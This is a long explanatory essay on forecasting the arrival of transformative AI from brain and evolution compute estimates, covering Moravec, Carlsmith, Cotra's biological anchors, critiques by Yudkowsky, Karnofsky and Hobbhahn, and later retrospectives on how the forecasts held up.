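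The test also doesn't show that the best models see worse than people. Individual people, working without tools, correctly answered 91% of the original questions in each group, while GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered about 98% of all the questions on a single attempt. The questions are also an unusual sample, because the researchers kept only those that people found easy and at least one model had failed. Like the famous examples that Narayanan complains about, they leave out tasks that are easy for both people and models or hard for both.

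The exam involves no movement. Each model answered one question at a time, and the pictures were still. A robot that can't tell how many keys are bunched on a ring could walk around the table for a better view, or pick them up and feel them. But it also has to judge positions many times a second, control its grip and keep its balance, and a mistake may break a glass. The results therefore bear on the half of Brooks's claim that concerns perception, while evidence about movement has to come from robots.

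### Was intelligence hard to evolve at all?

A bolder argument treats intelligence as a whole. A blind process produced it, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued along these lines, and Shulman and Bostrom set out the steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. So human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.
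3. If it was not extremely hard to evolve, it is not extremely hard for engineers to build.
4. If it is not extremely hard to build, engineers will probably build it before long.

Engineers have advantages over evolution. Mutations that have always been fatal keep occurring in nature, and much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as defenses against parasites. An engineer could select for intelligence alone. Shulman and Bostrom still think step 3 needs separate evidence, because we can't learn from the history of life how good engineers are at finding designs.

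Most of their paper concerns step 2, which is subject to a selection effect, a bias that arises because we could have observed only some of the possible outcomes. Suppose a million planets have life. If intelligence evolves easily, it appears on 500,000 of them, and if it is hard to evolve, it appears on one. Before looking at any evidence, we think the two possibilities are equally likely.

Every civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether there are 500,000 civilizations or just one. On this reasoning, our existence leaves the odds that intelligence evolves easily at 50–50. An outsider who picked one planet at random and found intelligent life there would have excellent evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because that result would be 500,000 times as likely if it did. We didn't pick Earth at random, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence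 had evolved.

Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to reason. It follows from the self-sampling assumption, under which we should reason as if we were a random member of the set of all observers. A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, adds that our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. In the example, it would put the odds at 500,000 to 1 in favor of easy intelligence. It also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it, which many people find absurd.

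### Octopuses and crows

Under the self-sampling assumption, some evidence from evolution remains usable despite the selection effect. Observers must find that intelligence evolved once among their own ancestors, but they need not find it anywhere else. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which humans didn't need. If it evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and we initially consider both figures equally likely, then finding bats that use it makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

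Clever animals outside our line of descent are similar evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Moravec's 1980 account describes an octopus presented with a lobster in a corked glass bowl. It probed the bowl from several angles, then wrapped some arms around the bowl and another around the cork, pulled, and ate the lobster. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

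Complex learning and tool use probably didn't depend on a single lucky event after the worm-like ancestor that humans, octopuses and crows share. Luck could have mattered earlier, since all three inherited neurons, which may have evolved only once. Octopus brains might also work in a way that couldn't be scaled up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can't be scaled up to run a company.

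The number of times each ability evolved is also evidence against Brooks's ranking. Eyes evolved in many groups of animals, and insects, birds and bats each evolved flight, but human-level language and reasoning appeared only once. This suggests that seeing and moving evolved easily, while reasoning required luck. However, the count may make reasoning seem harder to evolve than it is, because the first species to develop technology could prevent others from following, and humans, who were first, have driven many other species extinct.

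### What the gaps can hide

The selection effect also distorts the dates. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the successes. In one success, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks took much less time than the others, but the three hard ones took similar times, and so would a lock that takes a million years on average. A nearly impossible step in evolution could likewise have left a gap no longer than a moderately hard step would.

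Hanson's model does limit how many such steps there were. Hard steps should be spread fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the time available. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years. If there were seven hard steps, only 21% of Earth-like planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as ours did, so hundreds of hard steps are very unlikely. Probably at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

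Even one hard step could make intelligence extremely rare. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that it probably is rare, because humans appeared so late in Earth's habitable period. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. It would be a coincidence if the time intelligence usually takes to evolve matched the life of a planet, so Carter thought it probably takes far longer and that most Earth-like planets never produce it.

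The fossil record is least useful for judging how hard it will be for AI to get from a crow's abilities to a person's, because that step evolved only once. Engineers now have direct evidence about this step, since machines can already use language and prove theorems. It is still hard to build a robot that can find its way through an unfamiliar wood and make a tool there, as a crow can, even though similar abilities evolved more than once.

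## Turning brains and evolution into an estimate of computing needs

Since neither years nor numbers of animals reliably measure how hard an ability is to engineer, some forecasters count computation instead. They estimate how much arithmetic a brain does, or how much all the brains in evolutionary history did, then work out when an AI developer could afford the same amount.

The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. Forecasters measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second and the computation needed to train an AI in total FLOP. Both numbers are very large, so forecasters write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^15 is a 1 followed by 15 zeros, and 10^16 is ten times as much.

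### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. His calculation has four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each one signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image.
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
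3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion (10^9) instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used the brain estimate and the falling price of computers to predict that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

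Moravec found some support in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power that he attributed to a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, because the game is so unlike the problems brains evolved to solve. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the comparison is weak evidence.

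The result depends heavily on what the retina does and on how we scale it up. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed this estimate and many others for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He points out that besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

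The brain could be 1,000 to a million times the retina, depending on whether we compare mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by that range gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Using the estimate from neural networks instead gives 10^16 to 10^20.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, looked for an amount of computing that would be enough to do what the brain does. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough to build a bridge there, but a better design might need far fewer.

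The method he trusts most counts signals. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons through connections called synapses. Here is the calculation with a value from the middle of each of his ranges:

- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Take 3 × 10^14.
- Each neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Take 0.3, which gives about 10^14 signals through synapses each second.
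- Modeling the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Take 10, which gives 10^15 FLOP per second.
- The brain also has about 10^11 neurons, and modeling how one neuron "decides" whether to spike takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second. Take 10,000, which gives another 10^15.

The total is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. The low and high ends of the ranges give roughly 10^13 and 10^17. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within this range too, though he is less sure of it. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, to add little because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise.

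Many earlier writers multiplied the same quantities. In 1989 Ralph Merkle assumed 10^15 synapses working ten times a second and got 10^16 operations per second. In 1998 Nick Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second and got 10^17. Carlsmith notes that such estimates differ mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate they assume. Their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because a flaw in the shared method would affect them all.

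The most important disagreement is over how much detail a model of the brain needs. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that it would take 10^15 FLOP per second to simulate the brain as groups of neurons, and 10^43 to simulate individual molecules. Some researchers have trained a neural network to imitate a single neuron in fine detail, and scaling up their model could imply 10^21 FLOP per second for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modeling each one may be unnecessary.

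Neuroscience can't yet settle this. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated computer chip, which was close to the experiment Brooks had imagined. They could record and change anything they liked, but the methods still didn't explain how the chip processed information.

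### Brain regions, energy and communication

Carlsmith also tried scaling up from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images. An image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognize ten pictures a second, and matching that speed would take the network 10^10 FLOP per second. If recognizing images as well as people do took 100 times as much computing, and if this task used 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. Carlsmith calls the factor of 100 and the 1% "very made-up", and other choices gave results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

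The brain's energy use suggests a possible upper limit on the computing needed to match it. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and the brain's 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. An ideal computer that erased one bit per FLOP could do that many FLOP per second on the same power, but only about 10^19 if its circuits multiplied the way current chips do. The limit isn't strict, because the brain may not use operations like FLOP and, in theory, a computation can erase very few bits.

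Another method starts from how quickly the brain moves information. AI Impacts estimated how often signals cross connections in the brain, then used the ratio of communication to arithmetic in eight supercomputers to convert that into a range of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, thought the brain's communication looked no better than that of a single V100, an Nvidia chip that performs up to 10^14 FLOP per second. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate and gave them little weight.

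He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. In 2020, ten V100 GPUs cost about $100,000 and could reach 10^15 FLOP per second if memory and communication didn't slow them down. Nobody had AGI, so hardware as fast as a brain wasn't enough by itself.

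Developers also had to create the software, which in machine learning means training it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10^10 it used to classify a picture.

### From running a model to training one

Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around the computation needed for training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much it would take to train a "transformative model", one that could raise the world economy's growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Her main formula is:

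training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the computation the model does per second when it works at human speed. *H* is the horizon, the number of seconds the model must act before its developers can tell whether it did well. *N* is the number of attempts of that length the model needs to learn from.

Cotra set *F* at about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, because machines tend to be less efficient than organisms. Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the machines typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra treated running a model as similar to using energy. But such comparisons depend a lot on the choice of measure, as the attempts to compare birds with aircraft showed.

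*N* depends on how many parameters the model has. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they play a role loosely similar to synapses. Cotra estimated from the networks of the time that a model of this size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She calculated *N* with a rule based on earlier training runs, *N* = 1,700 × *P*^0.8, where *P* is the number of parameters. Under this rule, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many attempts.

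With 3 × 10^14 parameters, *N* is about 6.5 × 10^14. If each attempt lasts a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the formula gives 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's median for a one-year horizon is 10^38. She combined wide ranges for each input, so single middle values don't reproduce her results exactly. For the shortest horizons, these values give about 20 times her median.

The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, so its horizon is short. But a transformative model would probably have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does, and AI in 2020 learned very slowly. GPT-3 had trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar, which played the video game *StarCraft*, had about 400,000 years of practice. People may learn quickly because natural selection improved our ability to learn,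 and each test of that ability took about a generation. The horizon for training a machine to learn as well might then be months or years.

It could also be much shorter. Children brush their teeth because adults approve, without waiting years to find out what happens if they don't. Human feedback could guide an AI in the same way. A model might also learn the short steps of reasoning that make up a long plan, or learn a general method, such as the rules of arithmetic, from small cases and apply it to larger ones.

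*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports later experiments with AI that learns by trial and error. The computation needed followed the kind of formula Cotra had assumed, with a similar exponent, but the multiplier varied a lot between tasks. These results support the form of her formula but don't show which horizon to use.

### The six anchors

Cotra gave some probability to each of six biological anchors. The medians below are for the algorithms and network designs of 2020.

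| Anchor | Biological quantity or assumption | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized model, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized model, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
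| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized model, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | None given | 10% |

Some later summaries give different figures. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, for example, mentions five anchors and 10^45 FLOP for evolution, but the original has six anchors and 10^41.

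For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds (about 32 years) to get 10^24 FLOP. AlphaStar had already used about a tenth of that. She considered a lifetime's learning more like manufacturing something than running it, so she multiplied by 1,000 to get 10^27.

That still left a substantial chance that companies could already afford to train a transformative model. Cotra reasoned that if so little computation were enough, someone would probably have trained one already. She ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27, which raised the median to 10^28. This step removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, which is one reason she gave that anchor a weight of only 5%.

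The genome anchor starts from the idea that evolution searched through genomes rather than through every possible brain. A genome holds only about 750 million bytes but builds a brain with far more connections than that. Cotra doubted that engineers could soon design anything as compact. She gave the anchor some weight mainly because the genome might indicate how much of a model's training has to involve long horizons.

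The three brain-sized networks together get 65% of the weight. Cotra thought the medium horizon was the most likely, because a model that learns from hours or days of work could probably do much more than one that learns from seconds. She saw the long horizon as a cautious default. She put the chance that this much computation or less would be enough at about 80%, but could see how someone else might put it at one in three.

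The weights are personal judgments, and the medians in the table differ by a factor of 10 trillion. At an optimistic 10^17 FLOP per dollar, even the computing in the medium-horizon estimate would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020, several thousand times the world's annual output.

### Adding up evolution

Cotra estimated evolution's computation by multiplying time by population. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She took nematodes, a group of tiny worms, as the typical ancestor. About 10^21 of them may be alive at any time, each doing perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, for a total of 10^25 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

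The estimate is based on worms because they are so numerous that their nervous systems together do about as much computation as all human brains. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, and for most of evolutionary history there were no people.

Engineers could probably search more efficiently than evolution did by using smaller populations and clearer tests. Cotra left the median at 10^41 anyway, partly because she might have missed some of the computation.

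Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that Cotra's estimate for repeating evolution on a computer covers simulating our ancestors' neurons but not the world they evolved in, with its weather, food and predators. He doesn't know how much computation simulating that world would add, but thinks it could be many powers of ten. This matters most to people who treat the evolution anchor as an upper bound. Cotra herself left a 10% chance that training would take more computation than the anchor.

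Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed the anchor in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), working about ten hours a week for two months. They used a thermodynamic approach, which starts from energy instead of a count of neurons, and suggested an upper bound of 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP. They also listed reasons to doubt the anchor altogether. Their bound is lower than Cotra's number by less than a factor of six, a small difference given that her own range covers many powers of ten. The estimate could depend far more on how much of the environment an engineer would have to simulate.

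### When the computing becomes affordable

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the central idea as treating computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress. To turn FLOP into dates, Cotra projected three trends:

- Hardware gets cheaper. A dollar buys about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and the price halves every 2.5 years until a dollar buys 10^24.
- Spending grows. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the cost doubles every couple of years until it reaches 1% of the leading economy's GDP. After that it grows with GDP, at 3% a year.
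- Algorithms improve, so the same result takes less computation. The requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until the total improvement reaches a limit between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

A transformative model becomes affordable in the first year when:

spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms ≥ FLOP required in 2020

The left side is the effective compute that a developer can afford, meaning raw computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. An example is the medium-horizon anchor in 2045, when the price of hardware has halved eight times and a dollar buys about 10^20 FLOP. One percent of American GDP is then about $440 billion, assuming 3% annual growth from 2020. If spending has reached that limit, it buys about 4.5 × 10^31 FLOP. Better algorithms multiply this by 1,000, the most Cotra allowed for this anchor, giving 4.5 × 10^34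 FLOP. That is just above the requirement of 3 × 10^34, so on these simplified assumptions the date is in the mid-2040s.

Cotra did this for the full range of each anchor and combined the results using her weights. She assumed that if none of the anchors was high enough, transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

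The assumption about algorithms had the least research behind it. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her explanation for expecting slower progress on a transformative model. Researchers could work directly on the image test, whereas a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Algorithmic progress in the leading AI models turned out to be much faster than she assumed.

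### Bees, mice and a StarCraft player

In 2020, the only direct way to check the requirement was to train a transformative model, so Cotra used animals as intermediate checks. If her estimates were right, the AI models of the time should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which seemed roughly true to her. If the real requirement were 10 billion times higher, AI shouldn't have come close to matching even a fruit fly, whose brain is about a hundredth the size of a bee's. If it were 10 billion times lower, AI should have matched large birds or primates.

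This check assumes that the training requirement grows with brain size as her formula describes. It also requires a judgment about whether an image-recognition program is as capable as a bee. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* tried to make that judgment by comparing bees with programs that learn to recognize new kinds of images from a few examples. It concluded that the evidence broadly supported Cotra's framework and slightly favored the idea that a transformative model would need less computing power than a human brain.

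But a program built for one task should be more efficient than an animal that does many. Bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge distance, and would probably cope better with unusual images. The programs may therefore seem more efficient only because they had less to do.

A second check used mice, which can learn fairly complex tricks. Cotra supposed that learning a new video game as quickly as a person does would take a model larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's. With 3 billion parameters and an hour per attempt, her formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million. That estimate is consistent with the fact that nobody had built such a model.

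Under the genome anchor, the same training would have cost only $2 million to $3 million, because a mouse's genome is about as large as ours. Several groups had tried to build models that learn new skills this way, and none had got that far. Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

AlphaStar provided a check on the evolution anchor. Its training used less computation than one second of evolution, so if machines had to learn as inefficiently as evolution did, it should have been about as capable as an early jellyfish. Instead it beat professional *StarCraft* players. Machines had therefore learned some skills with far less computation than evolution used, though a game is a much narrower test than survival.

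Moravec had made similar comparisons for robots in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. He estimated that personal computers in 1999 had about as much computing power as an insect's nervous system, and that a rat's brain would take about 5 × 10^10 instructions a second. Cotra's figure for a mouse, a smaller animal, was about 20 times higher, which shows how uncertain such estimates are. Even if Moravec was right about insects, nobody in 1999 could make a robot that flew through a wood and landed on a flower, because the necessary programs and bodies didn't exist.

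One answer to *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines?* is that the count matters less than it used to. For decades, the brain was the only intelligent system that forecasters could measure. Now that AI matches or exceeds people at many skills, forecasters can measure how its performance improves with computing power. This is more useful for forecasting progress in programming than in housework, where robots are still well below human level.

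### What a robot needs besides computation

Cotra's date is for a transformative model, which could be an automated scientist with no body and could arrive long before a household robot. But a household robot might need much less computation, because it doesn't have to do original research.

Neither Carlsmith nor Cotra estimated what it takes to build a body. Carlsmith's figures cover only the brain's part of a task, so they include processing signals from the fingertips but not the fingertips themselves. A robot with no touch sensors in its hand can't feel a glass slipping, however powerful its computer is.

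Cotra also assumed that developers would have whatever data and training environments they needed. She thought that factory tasks such as tying knots, gluing and folding could probably be learned over short horizons, but acknowledged that collecting the data might not yet be practical or worth the money.

This could be a serious problem, judging by her own numbers. For the short-horizon anchor, 10^31 FLOP at 10^16 FLOP per second works out to 10^15 seconds of experience, or about 32 million years. A model can go through text and play computer games much faster than real time, but a physical robot has to act in real time. A million robots working day and night would need 32 years to collect that much experience. A robot that can use a smaller model would need less, and developers can also use videos, written text and simulations.

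OpenAI trained a robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube in simulation, which Cotra mentions as a way to reduce the need for equipment. But Sempere's objection to the evolution anchor also applies here, because simulating the world takes computation. A simple video game takes little, but a kitchen with wet sponges, tangled cables and food that changes shape could take a lot.

Finally, a robot has to run its model wherever it works. An Nvidia A100, a data-center chip from 2020, can do about 10^15 low-precision operations per second on 250 watts. That roughly matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but the chip uses over 12 times the brain's power. At Cotra's 10^16, a robot would need ten such chips. They would draw 2,500 watts and drain a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in 48 minutes, even without powering the motors. Newer chips do more per watt, and a robot can send some of the work to a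 data center. But a person reacts in about a quarter of a second, and a robot that is losing its balance has to respond without waiting for a slow connection.

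## Objections to the 2020 brain-based forecast, and how it has held up

Cotra's method uses the computation in a brain, a lifetime or evolution to estimate how much computation engineers will need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks these biological quantities are useless for that purpose. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through imaginary conversations with a series of forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988.

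At that time Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and he expected both supercomputers that fast and human-level AI by about 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, about eight years earlier than he expected, but nobody knew how to give such a machine human-level intelligence.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first of these, and being wrong about either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

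### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argues that chips and brains use computation as differently as they use energy. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because we know that chips and brains use energy in completely different ways. He argues that we are tempted to compare their computation only because we don't know how either of them turns it into intelligence.

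He points to one known difference. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so when we recognize a face, the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. It makes up for this by having billions of neurons work at once. A chip can do billions of steps one after another, so a job that takes a brain an enormous amount of computation might take a chip far less. Evolution differs from engineering even more, because it works without any understanding of what is being built. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander compares the forecast's method to that of a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do the same once they are as big as the Moon.

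Yudkowsky also thinks such estimates are predictably too high. Engineers rarely forget what they have learned, so the computation needed to build AGI by the most efficient known method only falls. In about 2006, someone online used evolution's total computation to argue that AGI was far away. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the number as absurdly large, though he didn't know which more efficient method would replace imitating evolution. By the same reasoning, a plan to train a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020 should look very inefficient by 2050.

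Cotra assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce the computation required. Yudkowsky tested this assumption by applying it to the past. If the requirement halved every two to three years, it would have fallen about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021. With 50 times the computing power, researchers using only the methods of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI of 2021. He found this implausible, because in 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks with several layers.

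This check could reveal that the discount is too small, or that a discount is the wrong way to describe an invention that makes something possible for the first time. Later measurements support the first possibility. The second is harder to test, because once researchers have an invention, they can usually describe it as a reduction in computation. Yudkowsky's example of a possible new method was mixture-of-experts, in which only a few parts of a network process each input. He doubted that it would succeed, but many leading models now use it, and forecasters count it as ordinary algorithmic progress.

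### A bound instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote her forecast, agreed with many of the criticisms. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on a brain-sized network. He still valued the calculation as a rough limit on how long they would take, because by the time companies can afford the brute-force route, they will probably have taken it or found something cheaper.

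Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. Cotra projected that by 2060 companies could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing. Researchers would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems.

The limit holds only if the compute-heavy route works. Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't, and that a network with GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, even if scaled up to the size of a brain. Models based on that design have improved much more than he expected, but developers have also changed how they train them, so nobody has tested his exact prediction.

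An upper limit also can't show that an early date is unlikely. Karnofsky nevertheless had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. His reasons were that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right training data, that long-horizon training would still cost too much, and that he saw no particular reason to expect a completely new approach by then. These judgments have held up less well than the limit. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective, most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

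Karnofsky also answered the argument about 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought computation roughly met those conditions. This is a good reason to treat computation as more informative than watts, but a weaker reason to think that AGI needs about as much computation as a brain. AI could improve steadily with computation and still reach human level with a thousand times less or more than a brain uses.

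### A few inputs that mattered most

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. If the price falls far enough, developers can afford any amount of computing, even enough to simulate hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast depends on assumptions, and that working out a date from them is still useful. But he agrees that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak inputs. The input that mattered turned out to be the forecast of algorithmic progress, which Nostalgebraist had mentioned almost as an afterthought.

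In 2022 Alexander tested the model by changing several inputs at once. He made algorithms improve faster, but he also slowed the fall in hardware prices, cut the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1% and changed the weights on the anchors. Some of these changes made the date earlier and others made it later, so they partly canceled out. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the model look sturdy. Changing the algorithm input alone would have been a better test.

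Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, went through the inputs more systematically in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He kept Cotra's structure and replaced the numbers he disagreed with.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
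| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Computation the model needs compared with a brain | 10 times as much | About a third as much |
| Combined weight of the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% |
| Median date when the computing is affordable | About 2052 | About 2036 |

He thought a machine might need less computation than a brain because a network can learn from far more data, and from many copies working in parallel, while a person learns from one stream of experience. He also pointed out that AI was starting to help improve AI, which the model left out. For example, AI was finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

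Hobbhahn also objected that the model understated the uncertainty. Cotra gave wide ranges for the computation required, but single values for how fast hardware prices fell and algorithms improved. Errors in those rates compound every year. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

Hobbhahn also made mistakes. He expected hardware progress to slow, then decided he had been wrong because AI chips were moving to faster, lower-precision arithmetic. By December 2023, his median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2030 or earlier, and he saw a substantial chance that AI able to automate most jobs would arrive before 2026, which did not happen.

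### Revisions and a feedback loop

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median forecast 12 years earlier, to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversations with colleagues, and less to events. A shift that large for those reasons shows that the original inputs left a lot of room for judgment.

In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson published a successor to her model for Open Philanthropy. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute.

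Davidson's model then simulates how quickly developers reach that point. As AI takes over some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, research speeds up and produces better AI, which takes over more of the work. AI's growing usefulness also attracts more investment. But each discovery takes more effort than the last, which slows progress. A 10,000-fold increase would take ten years at a constant growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, but Davidson expected it to take about three with the feedback. Alexander reports that these changes moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

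### The report card

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements of developments since 2020, and Alexander used the results to grade Cotra's forecast as well. Cotra and Davidson had both been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, even though Cotra was writing before the boom in data centers. They had left out the growing length of training runs, which contributed to the 3.6-fold annual growth in the physical computation used in training.

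The forecast's main error was about algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 3. Physical computation grew about 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute, the product of the two rates, grew about 10.7-fold. Alexander says the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold, which growth in physical computation alone was enough to match.

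The error had two parts. Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study implied an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year, and Cotra lowered that rate. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Researchers had already made most of the simple improvements on easy targets, such as matching an image-recognition network from 2012, but many remained at the frontier.

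To see how much this matters, suppose effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion-fold. That is roughly the distance from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train, to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. At a constant rate of growth, the time required is:

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(annual growth)

| Annual growth | Where the rate comes from | Years to grow a trillion-fold |
|---|---|---|
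| 2.5-fold | Crox's figure for Davidson's original model | 30.2 |
| 3.6-fold | Alexander's figure for both forecasts | 21.6 |
| 8.3-fold | The 3.6-fold forecast with only the algorithms corrected | 13.1 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's measurements | 11.7 |

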